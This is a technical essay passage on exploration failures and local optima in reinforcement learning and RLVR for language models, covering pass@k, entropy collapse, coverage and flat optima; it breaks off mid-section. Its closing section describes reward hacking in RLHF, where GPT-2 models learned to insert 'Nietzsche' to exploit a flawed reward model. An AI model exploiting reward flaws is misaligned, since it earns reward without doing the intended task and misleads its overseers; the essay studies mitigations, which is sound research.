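The standard example is the stag hunt. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare without knowing the other's choice. Suppose that each earns 4 if both hunt stag, a hunter who goes after stag alone loses 10, and hare always pays 1. If the partner hunts stag with probability $p$, stag is the better choice when

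$$4p-10(1-p)>1,$$

which means $p$ above 79%. Both hunting hare is an equilibrium, because neither hunter can gain by switching alone. Each hunter who chooses hare is right, given what the other does, although both would be better off with stag.

Two agents that each start with probability $p=0.5$ of hunting stag will settle on hare. Stag is worth −3 on average at first, so both learn to avoid it, and as each agent hunts stag less often, stag becomes worse for the other. By a hand calculation, if each agent instead starts with a random probability of hunting stag and follows the exact gradient of its own reward with respect to that probability, they end up hunting stag from about 9% of starting points.

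Reward randomisation, which Tang and colleagues proposed in 2021, gets around this by training agents with a policy gradient in several versions of the game, each with randomly altered payoffs, and then evaluating the resulting strategies with the original payoffs. Suppose the designer draws the payoff for hunting stag alone uniformly from between −10 and 0. Agents that start with a 50% chance of hunting stag learn to hunt it whenever that payoff is above −2, which happens in one game out of five. With ten altered games, the chance that at least one pair learns to hunt stag is 89%. This pair keeps hunting stag in the original game because each partner is now reliable enough to justify the risk.

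The same idea would work for the investment. The designer could waive the cost until the agent has learned to follow through. In a larger game, though, it may be hard to know which rewards to vary, and a change could be much less likely to help.

### A true local optimum

The danger of a loss is not necessary for agents to get stuck. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*, describe two agents that share the same reward and each choose between $a$ and $b$. They earn 2 if both choose $a$, 1 if both choose $b$, and 0 if their choices differ. If they choose $a$ with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the average reward is

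$$J=2pq+(1-p)(1-q)=1-p-q+3pq.$$

The slopes are $3q-1$ for the first agent and $3p-1$ for the second. If both probabilities are below 1/3, both slopes are negative, and the agents move towards choosing $b$ every time. Always choosing $b$ is a strict local maximum with a reward of 1, half the highest possible reward. By a hand calculation, the agents end up there from about 22% of starting points, including some where one probability is above 1/3.

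This does not contradict the convergence theorems for softmax policies, because those theorems concern a single policy that can change any action in any state. A central controller for both agents would have one probability for each of the four pairs of choices. Its average reward would be $2x_{aa}+x_{bb}$, where $x_{aa}$ and $x_{bb}$ are the probabilities of the two matching pairs. This function is linear, so every local maximum is also a global maximum, and the controller could shift probability directly from $(b,b)$ to $(a,a)$. Two separate agents can make that shift only by giving some probability to mismatched pairs, which earn no reward.

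Zhang and colleagues prove that an entropy bonus removes the inferior maximum if it is strong enough to curve the objective downwards more than the reward curves it upwards. By hand calculation, a weight of 0.75 is enough in their example. At the only remaining maximum, each agent chooses $a$ about 91% of the time, and the average reward is 1.66. If the designer then removes the bonus, the agents reach the full reward of 2.

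The theorem guarantees the best policy for reward plus the entropy bonus, which may be far from the best policy for reward alone. In the stag hunt, a bonus of weight 3.5 also leaves a single maximum, at which each hunter chooses stag only about 5% of the time. The bonus makes each partner less predictable, which is tolerable when a mismatch means a missed reward, but not when it means a loss of 10. If the bonus is then removed, both hunters end up choosing hare.

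## Whether pretrained language models escape the problem

Most agents in the earlier sections start with nearly random behaviour and have to find the narrow optimum by chance. A language model starts reinforcement learning after being pretrained to predict text from a huge collection that includes proofs and programs.

Suppose only one program solves a task, and it is 1,000 tokens long. (Tokens are the word fragments that a model produces one at a time.) A model that picked each token uniformly at random from 100,000 options would write this program with probability $10^{-5000}$. A model with 99% accuracy per token would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts, and one with 99.9% accuracy would succeed 37% of the time. Real tasks are more forgiving, because a model can correct a mistake later in the same answer and because many different texts are correct. For example, a proof can be worded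 in a fair number of ways even though its logic allows little variation.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) relies on this head start. The model writes an answer, and a program checks it, for example by running tests on code or comparing a final number with the known solution. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. This reward is as sparse and delayed as the one on the 20-choice lock, but RLVR can work if the model has enough coverage, meaning it already gives correct answers a usable probability.

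### When every sample fails

In GRPO, each answer in a group of $G$ gets an advantage based on how its reward $r_i$ compares with the others:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon}.$$

Here $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The update multiplies the gradient of each answer's log-probability by $\hat A_i$. If all the answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every $\hat A_i$ is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the hardest problems then contribute nothing to the reward-driven part of training. The same happens when all the answers are correct, but the model then has little left to learn from the problem.

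For a group of 16 answers, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^{16}$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on the problem.

| Success rate | Chance of at least one success in 16 | Average number of groups until the first success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 1% | 15% | 6.7 |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 625 |

At a success rate of 0.01%, the model has to write about 10,000 answers to a question before that question produces any gradient. But GRPO gives a rare success more weight. A single correct answer among 16 gets an advantage of about 3.9, while each correct answer gets 1 when half are correct.

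So pretraining removes the discovery problem where coverage is good, but not where it is very poor. Researchers dispute whether RLVR ever extends the range of problems a model can solve.

### The evidence for sharpening

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that RLVR mostly performs distribution sharpening, concentrating probability on answers the model already favours. A model can do this without finding a narrow optimum. They mainly measure pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of $k$ sampled answers solves. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k at large $k$ indicates how many problems the model can solve at all.

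They compared open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, before and after RLVR. On six mathematics benchmarks, the trained models did better at $k=1$, but the base models overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, one of the six, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at $k=128$. Tests on programming and on mathematics with images showed the same pattern.

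The training curves are more direct evidence. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. On a set of competition problems, the base model solved almost all the problems that the trained model solved.

Training can raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its average chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 1% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and the second 0.1% of the time. Its average accuracy has risen from 25.5% to 45%, but its average pass@256 has dropped from 96% to 61%.

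Yue and colleagues also compared six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, a later variant of GRPO. To measure how much of the base model's potential each one left unused, they subtracted the trained model's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256. On problems similar to the training set, this gap was between 42.6 and 43.9 points for all six, so the choice of algorithm made little difference. By contrast, distillation, where a model learns to imitate a stronger model's written solutions, raised the whole pass@k curve above the base model's.

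### How far to trust pass@k

A model can get the right final number by luck, and this becomes more likely as $k$ grows. Answers on AIME, an American competition exam, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. To check for lucky answers, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME it had one for five of six, excluding an ambiguous case. These samples are small, but the results on code support the same conclusion, since lucky guesses rarely pass a full set of tests.

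Another check seems weaker. For two AIME problems, Yue and colleagues measured how well the base model predicted each token of the trained model's answers, and found that it predicted them about as well as its own more typical answers. They conclude that the base model could already have produced these reasoning paths. But their measure, perplexity, averages over all the tokens in an answer, so it could easily miss the one unlikely step that makes a solution new. If a 1,000-token solution depends on one token that the base model would choose once in a million tries, that token raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%.

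A more basic difficulty is that a softmax never gives any answer a probability of exactly zero. With a large enough $k$, the base model can therefore produce every correct answer, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. If training raised the success rate on a problem from 0.01% to 50%, the solution would probably look new at $k=256$, where the base model has a 2.5% chance of solving the problem, but would look like sharpening at $k=100{,}000$. The practical question is whether training can make a solution usable when the base model would need too many samples to find it.

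### Evidence for new solutions

The best-known opposing result is *ProRL*, by Liu and colleagues (2025), who trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trained model solved some tasks that the starting model failed regardless of how many answers it generated. Pass@k at large $k$ rose most where the starting model had been weak, but hardly rose or even fell on some mathematics tasks that the starting model already handled well.

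This result suggests that the duration and variety of training matter, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the starting model had already learned from a stronger model's solutions. Some of the starting model's failures on unfamiliar puzzles may also have come from misunderstanding the required format, which is easier to fix than a lack of reasoning ability.

The DELTA study, by Sun and colleagues (2025), used families of synthetic programming problems to test whether a model could learn a new algorithm. On some families, the starting model failed even with many attempts, and rewarding only fully correct programs produced no progress. Sun and colleagues therefore began with a warm-up stage that gave partial credit for the tests a program passed, then switched to the strict reward. The success rate stayed near zero for a long period, then rose abruptly to almost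 100%. This is stronger evidence that the model learned something new than a few extra points on a mathematics benchmark, because the problems were built to be unfamiliar and the starting success rate was so low. However, the partial credit was essential, and many real problems have no such measure of progress.

Cai and colleagues obtained the newest result with a method for finding the edge of a model's ability. They sample 256 answers to each training problem, repeat this with three random seeds, and sort the problems by how many attempts the first success takes. A teacher then writes solutions to ten problems that the model solves only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it just fails to solve in 256. The model learns from these solutions, then trains with ordinary GRPO on a range of problems suited to its current level. They run this cycle three times.

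They tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on two years of AIME and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Ordinary RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points relative to the base models, in line with the results of Yue and colleagues. The new method raised it by 9.8 points and improved pass@1 for every model.

The improvement can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone, because the method also uses the teacher's solutions, and distillation was already known to extend the range of problems a model can solve. Interestingly, the method needed few of these solutions, at most 60 over the three rounds. The size of the gain is also less certain than it looks, because each year's AIME benchmark has only 30 problems. If the three benchmarks count equally, one extra AIME problem raises the average by 1.1 points.

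### How better odds can look like new ability

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because making a model more reliable at familiar steps can let it solve unfamiliar problems. Suppose a hard problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 40% of the time. It solves the problem about 0.01% of the time, and its pass@256 is under 3%. If training on easier problems raises its accuracy to 60% per step, it solves the problem about 0.6% of the time, and its pass@256 is 79%.

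In this example, the complete solution went from practically unreachable to easy to find by sampling, so GRPO can now learn from it. One could still call the change sharpening, because no single step is new to the model. RLVR can therefore expand the set of problems a model can practically solve without teaching it new steps, as long as the skills it improves carry over to harder problems. Yue and colleagues found the opposite overall effect in the models they studied, where the odds of success improved on some problems but worsened on others.

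These experiments all use fairly small open models, so they provide little direct evidence about the largest current systems, whose developers can train them for much longer and on many more tasks.

### Falling entropy

Part of the explanation for the shrinking reach is that a model's answers become less varied during training. For a softmax policy, a small change $\Delta\theta_a$ in the logit of each action $a$ changes the entropy $H$ by about

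$$\Delta H\approx-\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log\pi(a),\,\Delta\theta_a\big),$$

where the covariance is over actions drawn from the policy. Entropy falls when the logits that rise belong to actions that were already likely. In RLVR this happens most of the time, because a pretrained model's favourite continuation is often a good one. A rare continuation that turns out well has the opposite effect, but the model seldom samples one.

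Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted a simple curve to this decline. Across many training runs without any measure to maintain entropy, performance $R$ followed

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b,$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ that depend on the model and the data. The formula implies a ceiling of $b-a$, which the model reaches when its entropy hits zero. It would mean that the model trades variety for accuracy and stops improving when it has no variety left. Early measurements could then predict how well a run will end. As a remedy, Cui and colleagues restrict the updates on the tokens that contribute most to the covariance.

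The fit shows that entropy and reward move together, but it doesn't show that low entropy causes the ceiling. A model that has mastered its training problems would also have low entropy. Yue and colleagues tested the link by raising the trained model's sampling temperature, which makes its choices more random, until its entropy matched the base model's. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. So lower entropy accounts for some of the lost reach, but adding randomness after training doesn't fully restore it.

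### Rewards that barely vary

Low variance in the reward can slow learning even when the reward itself is accurate. The policy gradient is an average of $(r-J)\nabla\log\pi$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality its length is at most

$$\lVert\nabla J\rVert\le\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(r)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb E\,\lVert\nabla\log\pi\rVert^2}.$$

If nearly all the answers a model is likely to give earn the same reward, the gradient is small, however good some unlikely answer might be. With a reward of 0 or 1 and a success rate of $p$, the standard deviation of the reward is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This is about 0.01 at a success rate of 0.01%, compared with 0.5 at a success rate of 50%.

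Razin and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study this for reward models, networks that score answers where no program can check them. They prove that low reward variance makes the objective flat and training slow. A reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly can therefore train a language model more slowly than a less accurate one, if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the language model produces. The best reward model also depends on the language model being trained, since two language models may produce very different answers.

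The same reasoning explains why partial credit helped in the DELTA study. A failed program that passes three of ten tests scores higher than one that passes none, so scores vary even within a group of failed programs, and GRPO can compare them.

### Coverage collapse

Entropy measures variety in general. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, look specifically at the probability of the best answers. They measure a policy's coverage by

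$$\mathcal C_\pi=\mathbb E_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\text{best answers}\mid x)}\right],$$

the average, over questions $x$, of how many samples the model needs to find a best answer. A lower number is better. In the example with two problems, it rises from 51 to about 500, even though average accuracy improves.

They prove that REINFORCE can be extremely slow even from a good start. For any target shortfall $\varepsilon$ up to 1/64, they construct a bandit where the starting policy needs at most six samples on average to find the best answer. During training, that number grows to

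$$\exp\!\big(\Theta(1/\sqrt{\varepsilon})\big)$$

while the average reward keeps rising, and the time to recover is at least proportional to it. The proof uses exact gradients and a separate logit for every answer, so neither sampling noise nor shared parameters cause the slowdown. It is the softmax plateau again, now from a start that looks favourable. Simply sampling a few answers from the starting model and keeping the best would have worked at once.

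The theorem still holds when the objective includes a KL penalty of any strength. This common addition discourages the policy from moving away from a reference policy, usually the starting model. A strong penalty keeps the model from becoming good enough, and a weak one takes effect only after coverage has collapsed. Yue and colleagues saw something similar in an actual language model, where a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

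The theorem applies to RLVR only with some caution. If a single question has a reward of 0 or 1, the average reward is the probability of a correct answer, so coverage can't get worse while the reward rises. The construction therefore requires intermediate rewards, which draw the policy toward decent answers. With strictly binary rewards, collapse has to come from noisy updates or from training on one question affecting another, since all questions share the same weights. Yue and colleagues did find more problems with zero accuracy after training than before.

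### Resetting the reference

Huang and colleagues propose keeping the KL penalty strong and periodically replacing the reference with the latest policy. If the model solves each of the resulting problems exactly, the policy after $t$ resets is

$$\pi_t(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{t\eta\,r(x,y)},$$

where a smaller $\eta$ means a stronger penalty. The best answers gain on all others at every reset, however rare they are. For a single decision with a table of logits, this is the exact natural policy gradient, which quickly overcame the three-arm plateau.

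The main result requires each policy only to be close enough to its target. The final shortfall is then at most $\log(2\,\mathcal C_{\text{base}})/(\eta T)$ after $T$ resets. For most questions (at least 82% when $T$ is 1,000), the model also stays at least half as likely as the starting model to give a best answer throughout training. For simplified versions of PPO and GRPO with resets, the numbers of samples and gradient steps grow only polynomially with $\mathcal C_{\text{base}}$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

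These full guarantees assume that the policy adjusts weights on fixed features and that the reward is linear in the same features. They also treat a whole answer as a single action. Beyond the proofs, the evidence is a simulated bandit experiment in which REINFORCE had a long plateau and the version with resets did not. ProRL used resets in a real language model because the penalty for moving away from a fixed reference had come to dominate training. But it combined them with several other changes, so its results don't show how much the resets contributed.

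The guarantee also depends on the starting model's coverage, which resets can preserve but don't create. If the model gives a correct answer once in a billion attempts, $\mathcal C_{\text{base}}$ is a billion and the bound on the number of samples is too large to be useful.

### Models that stop trying new actions

A language model that acts over many turns has to explore within the task as well as during training. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Greedy Agents*, tested exploration within a task using text versions of multi-armed bandits. In each of 50 rounds, Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters read a record of their earlier choices and rewards, wrote some reasoning, and picked the next arm.

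With 10 arms, the smallest model tried 40% of them and the larger two tried 65%. With 20 arms, even the largest models tried only 45%. After about ten rounds, the models mostly repeated the best arm they had found. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about a quarter of the arms in the 10-arm task.

Lack of knowledge does not seem to be the main cause. Schmied and colleagues asked the 27-billion-parameter model to calculate which arm the UCB algorithm would pick, and its reasoning identified the correct arm 87% of the time. Yet in nearly two thirds of those cases, the model chose the best arm it had already tried. It chose the arm it had calculated in only about a quarter of them.

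The 55% figure, however, is weaker evidence of too little exploration than the 10-arm results. In a 20-arm task with medium noise, the two larger models lost less reward over 50 rounds than UCB did, which Schmied and colleagues attribute to the short horizon. An agent with so few rounds has little time to benefit from what it learns, so leaving arms untried was not clearly a mistake there.

They then fine-tuned the smaller two models on the bandit rewards, using a PPO-style objective with a KL penalty. Both models lost less reward afterwards. In the 10-arm task, the share of arms that the smallest model tried rose by 12 points, but only after an initial drop, so training would have appeared to reduce exploration in a shorter run. Adding a bonus of 1 for each untried arm during fine-tuning raised the share from 50% to 70% and further reduced the lost reward.

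A simpler change also helped. When the models had to try every arm once before choosing freely, they came close to optimal play, so their main weakness was in collecting information rather than using it. Training the smallest model to imitate UCB's choices also brought it to about UCB's level, which shows that its weights could represent a good exploration strategy that reinforcement learning had not found. Forcing every action once is practical with 20 arms, but not for proofs or programs, which have far too many possible answers to try each one.

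### Remedies for problems within reach

The remedies differ mainly in whether the model can learn anything from a problem on which all its sampled answers are wrong.

| Remedy | Can the model learn when every sample fails? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric clipping | no | language models |
| Pass@k objective | no | language models |
| Reference resets | no | proofs and a simulation; ProRL in combination |
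| Reward-weighted training on older samples | no | proofs and simulations for bandits |
| Partial credit | yes, if some failures score higher than others | DELTA study |
| Partial solutions as hints | yes, if the model can finish them | language models |
| Easier problems first | indirectly, through shared skills | language models, usually in combination |
| Teacher-written solutions | yes | Cai and colleagues; distillation |

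Asymmetric clipping comes from *DAPO*, by Yu and colleagues (2025). Ordinary PPO stops rewarding an increase in a token's probability once the increase exceeds 20% of the starting value. A token at 90% can therefore rise to certainty, but a token at 1% can only reach 1.2% before the model has to collect new samples. DAPO raises the limit on increases to 28% and leaves the limit on decreases at 20%, which gives rare tokens more room to grow and slows the fall in entropy. The change is modest by itself, since a token that hit the limit every time would still need 28 updates, instead of 38, to go from 0.01% to 10%.

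DAPO also discards groups in which the answers are all correct or all incorrect and samples other problems instead. This saves computation, but training then skips the hardest problems. Yue and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter DAPO model scored nearly 30 points above its base model at small $k$ but still fell behind it at large $k$.

Other methods train on pass@k directly. For a problem with success rate $p$, the objective is $1-(1-p)^k$, and its gradient is

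$$k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p.$$

On a single problem, this gradient points in the same direction as the ordinary gradient, but it weights problems differently. With $k=16$, a problem the model solves 1% of the time gets a weight of about 14, while one it solves 50% of the time gets about 0.0005. Training therefore puts little weight on problems the model already solves reliably and is less likely to make it worse at those it rarely solves. But $\nabla p$ is still tiny when $p$ is tiny, and a group of samples without a correct answer still gives no estimate of $\nabla p$.

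Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, analyse a different approach, in which the model takes many gradient steps on answers from an older version of itself. The usual advice is to refresh the samples as often as possible. In their method, the model collects samples from a policy $q$, takes $S$ steps towards imitating them in proportion to their reward, and only then collects new ones. If it fits the samples exactly, each action's new probability is

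$$\frac{q(a)\,r(a)}{\sum_b q(b)\,r(b)}.$$

In each round, the action with the highest reward becomes more likely relative to every other action, even if it is very rare. In the three-arm example, the best arm would overtake the safe one after 66 such rounds. With $S=1$, the method is plain REINFORCE, which at first lowers the best arm's probability.

Wang and colleagues prove that if the best of $K$ actions starts with a small probability $x$, plain REINFORCE takes on the order of $x^{-(K-1)}$ steps or more, while a suitable $S$ of order $1/x$ reduces this to about $x^{-1}\log(1/x)$. For ten actions and $x=1\%$, ignoring constants, that is $10^{18}$ steps compared with 460. The advantage comes from starting with a low probability on the best action. When that action is already the most likely one, a large $S$ can slow early progress, and the eventual convergence rate is $1/t$ for every $S$.

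The proofs assume unlimited samples, so the rare action always appears in the data with its correct weight. A real batch would often miss it, and imitating that batch would make it rarer still. Wang and colleagues say that nobody has yet checked which of their results hold in realistic settings. Several established methods that fine-tune a language model on its own correct answers do have the same structure.

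### Remedies for problems out of reach

Hints help by shortening the part of the solution that the model has to find. A model that gets each step right 40% of the time solves a ten-step problem 0.01% of the time. If the prompt includes the first seven steps, the model finishes the solution 6.4% of the time, and the chance that a group of 16 answers contains a success rises from 0.16% to 65%. Once the model's accuracy on each of the last three steps reaches 90%, the designer can shorten the hint to six steps, and the model still succeeds 29% of the time. QuestA, a 2025 method, adds partial solutions to hard questions during training in this way and reported gains in both pass@1 and pass@k.

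This is the same idea as starting episodes near the reward in a game, and it has the same limitation, since both require a known solution. A checker that can recognise a correct answer isn't enough. For an unsolved problem, the remaining options are partial credit and practice on easier problems.

Practice on easier problems helps with a hard one only if the skills carry over and the model improves enough to solve the hard problem occasionally. The choice of problems therefore has to change as the model improves. Cai and colleagues remeasure each model's success rates before every round. While most problems are unsolved, they avoid training on those alone, since most groups would then give no gradient. Once the remaining problems are mainly near the edge of the model's ability, they drop the easier ones.

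## Whether training favours flat optima over sharp ones

Earlier sections measured how narrow an optimum is by changing the agent's actions. But training changes a network's weights, and an optimum can be flat or sharp in those too. At a flat optimum, small changes to the weights barely affect the return. In supervised learning, researchers have long linked flat solutions to better performance on new data. Some now argue that reinforcement learning tends towards flat or simple solutions too, and that designers should strengthen this tendency because it keeps agents from exploiting mistakes in the reward. But the tendency could also keep agents from reaching a narrow optimum that the designer wants.

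### Flat in weights but brittle in actions

Neither kind of sharpness implies the other. Suppose an agent has learned the narrow route in the ten-choice task, and the logit of each right choice is 10 above that of the wrong one. The agent gets all ten right 99.95% of the time. Lowering all ten gaps from 10 to 9 reduces its return by less than 0.1%, so the policy is flat in these parameters, even though a single wrong choice loses the whole reward.

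Conversely, a wide hill can look sharp when measured by changes to the weights, if the network multiplies a weight by a large number. Suppose the agent's action on the wide hill from the two-hill example is 1,000 times some weight. An error of 0.1 in the action reduces the reward by only 0.5%, but changing the weight by 0.003 moves the action by 3 and loses almost all of the reward. With a smaller multiplier and a proportionally larger weight, the same behaviour would look flat.

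The link between the two is the network's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its output with respect to its weights. If the Jacobian is small, an optimum can be flat just because changing the network's weights hardly changes its output.

One way to reduce this problem is to compare policies by their behaviour. *SHAPO* (2026) distinguishes neighbourhoods of policies with similar weights from neighbourhoods of policies with similar functions. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) looks for a policy such that all policies within a given KL divergence of it (a measure of how much their action probabilities differ) also earn high reward, and this criterion is closer to sharpness over actions.

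### Cliffs in the reward surface

Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022), in *Cliff Diving*, plotted how return depends on a policy network's weights in 27 common tasks. They trained agents with PPO, took the best policy from each run, and changed its weights along two random directions. They scaled each direction to match the size of the network's weights, because a network can often compute the same function with larger weights in one layer and smaller ones in the next.

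Easy control tasks had wide peaks, some of which filled the whole plot. Atari games with sparse rewards had surfaces that were mostly flat or very noisy. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the standard deviation of the return averaged more than five times its mean. The agents had learned little in most of these games, so the plots show the surface around poor policies and don't show whether the best strategies are sharp.

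Random directions are also a poor guide to where training goes next. Sullivan and colleagues therefore estimated the policy gradient from a million steps and measured the return along it. In almost every task they found some "cliffs", where the return rose or stayed level for a short distance and then dropped sharply. The most extreme were in easy tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart.

To test whether cliffs affect training, Sullivan and colleagues ran a few updates from 12 policies that faced a cliff and 12 that did not. A2C lost reward at the cliffs under all eight combinations of settings and gained reward elsewhere under seven. In one typical case it lost 4% at the cliffs and gained 2.3% elsewhere. PPO's average reward never changed by more than 0.4% in either group. They conclude that PPO avoids the cliffs, but it hardly improved the other policies either, so it may simply have changed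 the policies less.

Large steps could also explain a preference for flat optima. Near the top of a peak where the second derivative has size $c$, gradient ascent with step size $\eta$ settles only if $\eta c<2$. Without action noise, $c$ is 200 on the narrow hill and 1 on the wide one. With a step size of 0.1, an agent near the top of the wide hill settles there, but one near the top of the narrow hill overshoots and can land on the flat ground beyond. A small enough step removes this effect.

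### Flat rewards and robust policies

Designers can also seek flat optima deliberately. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method from supervised learning, improves the worst result within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights. For a return, the objective is

$$\max_\theta\;\min_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}J(\theta+\epsilon).$$

Each update first moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that lowers the return fastest, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights.

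In the two-hill example, if the only parameter is the action itself, the two peaks have equal worst-case rewards at $\rho\approx0.12$, and the wide hill is better at larger $\rho$. As with action noise, this changes which hill is best but doesn't move an agent from one to the other, because the top of the narrow hill is still a local maximum of the worst-case reward.

Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, connect flatness in the weights to tolerance of changed actions. They argue that this tolerance also helps when the environment's responses or the reward function change, and they report consistent benefits across simulated tasks. Such tolerance is useful for a robot that will meet conditions its designers did not simulate. But the ten-choice policy shows that the link can't hold for every network, because flatness implies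 tolerance of action errors only to the extent that changing the weights changes the actions.

### Why a simpler policy can win on limited data

Singular learning theory gives a different account of what training favours. It studies statistical models in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning. The paper defines regret as the best achievable return minus the policy's own.

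Their measure of complexity is the local learning coefficient, $\lambda$. Near a given policy, the volume of weight settings whose regret is within $\varepsilon$ of that policy's shrinks roughly like $\varepsilon^\lambda$ as $\varepsilon$ gets smaller. A policy with a higher $\lambda$ has fewer combinations of weights that can vary without changing its regret much.

If the regret curves upwards in $d$ directions and is level in the rest, $\lambda$ is $d/2$ however steep the curves are, whereas ordinary sharpness increases with steepness. Both hills in the two-hill example therefore have $\lambda=1/2$, even though one is ten times as wide.

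Elliott and colleagues study an idealised Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all possible weights. After $n$ episodes it gives weights $\theta$ a probability proportional to

$$e^{-nG_n(\theta)}\,\varphi(\theta),$$

where $G_n$ is the regret estimated from the episodes and $\varphi$ is the learner's initial belief. They prove that the total probability in a small region around a policy is governed by

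$$F_n\approx nG_n+\lambda\log n,$$

and the region with the lowest $F_n$ gets the most probability. The first term grows faster, so lower regret wins in the end. With little data, a simpler policy can win despite its higher regret, because far more weight settings produce it. If the better policy's coefficient is higher by $\delta\lambda$ and its regret lower by $\delta G$, the learner switches when

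$$\frac{n}{\log n}=\frac{\delta\lambda}{\delta G}.$$

For example, if the coefficients are 28 and 126, the switch comes after about 8,900 episodes when the regrets differ by 0.1 and after about 114,000 when they differ by 0.01.

### From corner to cheese

Elliott and colleagues tested whether ordinary training follows the same order. They used plain REINFORCE to train a deep network to move a mouse around an 11×11 grid. The mouse earned a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, with a discount that favoured short routes. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top left corner in about 40% of episodes and in a random square in the rest.

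Training went through three stages. The mouse first moved up or left with equal probability, wherever it was. It then headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if that was on the way. Finally, it went straight to the cheese. Averaged over 25 runs, the estimates of $\lambda$ in these stages were 28, 126 and 329. At each transition, the regret fell sharply while $\lambda$ rose, a pattern that Elliott and colleagues call "opposing staircases".

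The result fits the theory, but other explanations also predict this order. Moving up and left helps in every episode with the cheese in the corner, so the gradient for those moves is strong from the beginning. Elliott and colleagues also chose the settings for this experiment to maximise the number of runs with both transitions. With other settings, some runs skipped the middle stage.

Late in training, $\lambda$ gradually declined while the mouse's behaviour stayed nearly the same. This is more direct evidence that training drifts towards simpler weights, and it shows why this drift need not change the agent's strategy.

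The largest gap is between the Bayesian learner and gradient training. The learner considers all weights at once, so its belief can jump to a distant region, while gradient training only follows the local slope. By a rough calculation that ignores sampling noise, the learner would favour the narrow hill over the wide one by more than 1,000 to 1 after ten episodes, but an agent following the gradient on the wide hill would stay there. Elliott and colleagues call the relation between Bayesian learning and gradient training an open problem. Their theorem also requires that no episode can earn more than the best policy's average from the same start, which rules out many tasks with chance events. For inferior local optima, it needs a further condition that must be checked case by case.

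### Whether exploits of a flawed reward are sharp

Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward function instead of doing the intended task. It is a common problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a reward model learns from people's choices between answers and a language model then trains on the reward model's scores.

The LessWrong post *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* proposed that such exploits tend to be sharp. The quality of a text depends on many word choices together, so using a few particular words more often should not improve it dramatically. If that change raises the reward a great deal, the reward is probably wrong.

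During PPO training, the method uses the model's most likely next token at each position. If that token's estimated advantage is far above that of the tokens the model samples, an extra update lowers the top token's probability. The penalty is larger when that probability is already high.

The test used GPT-2 small and a reward model that scored how positive a text was, usually between −0.5 and 0.5. Any text containing the word "Nietzsche" got 1.0 instead. Across 50 models trained with each method, the word appeared in 85% of the texts from ordinary RLHF and 26% of those from the new method. The two methods had about the same scores without the bonus. But the new method's models also began to exploit the bonus near the end of training, so a longer run might have reduced the difference.

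In a second experiment, ordinary RLHF models received an extra reward of 1.0 every time they used the word. Changing their weights along the direction of greatest curvature revealed large peaks, compared with smaller ones for models trained without the bonus. For small weight changes, however, the curvature was similar in both groups. The bonus had no upper limit, which could make a peak taller and steeper without making it narrower.

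One reader of *Greedy-Advantage-Aware RLHF* pointed out that the experiment seems designed to suit the method, because a single token earned the bonus and the method penalises a single token at each position. The method might miss an exploit that several different words could trigger. The reader suggested training on one reward model and judging the results with another, which would be closer to real use.

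### Penalising large gradients

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, provide a theory and much broader tests. They distinguish the true reward from the proxy that training uses, and maximise

$$J(\theta)-\gamma\,\lVert\nabla J(\theta)\rVert^2,$$

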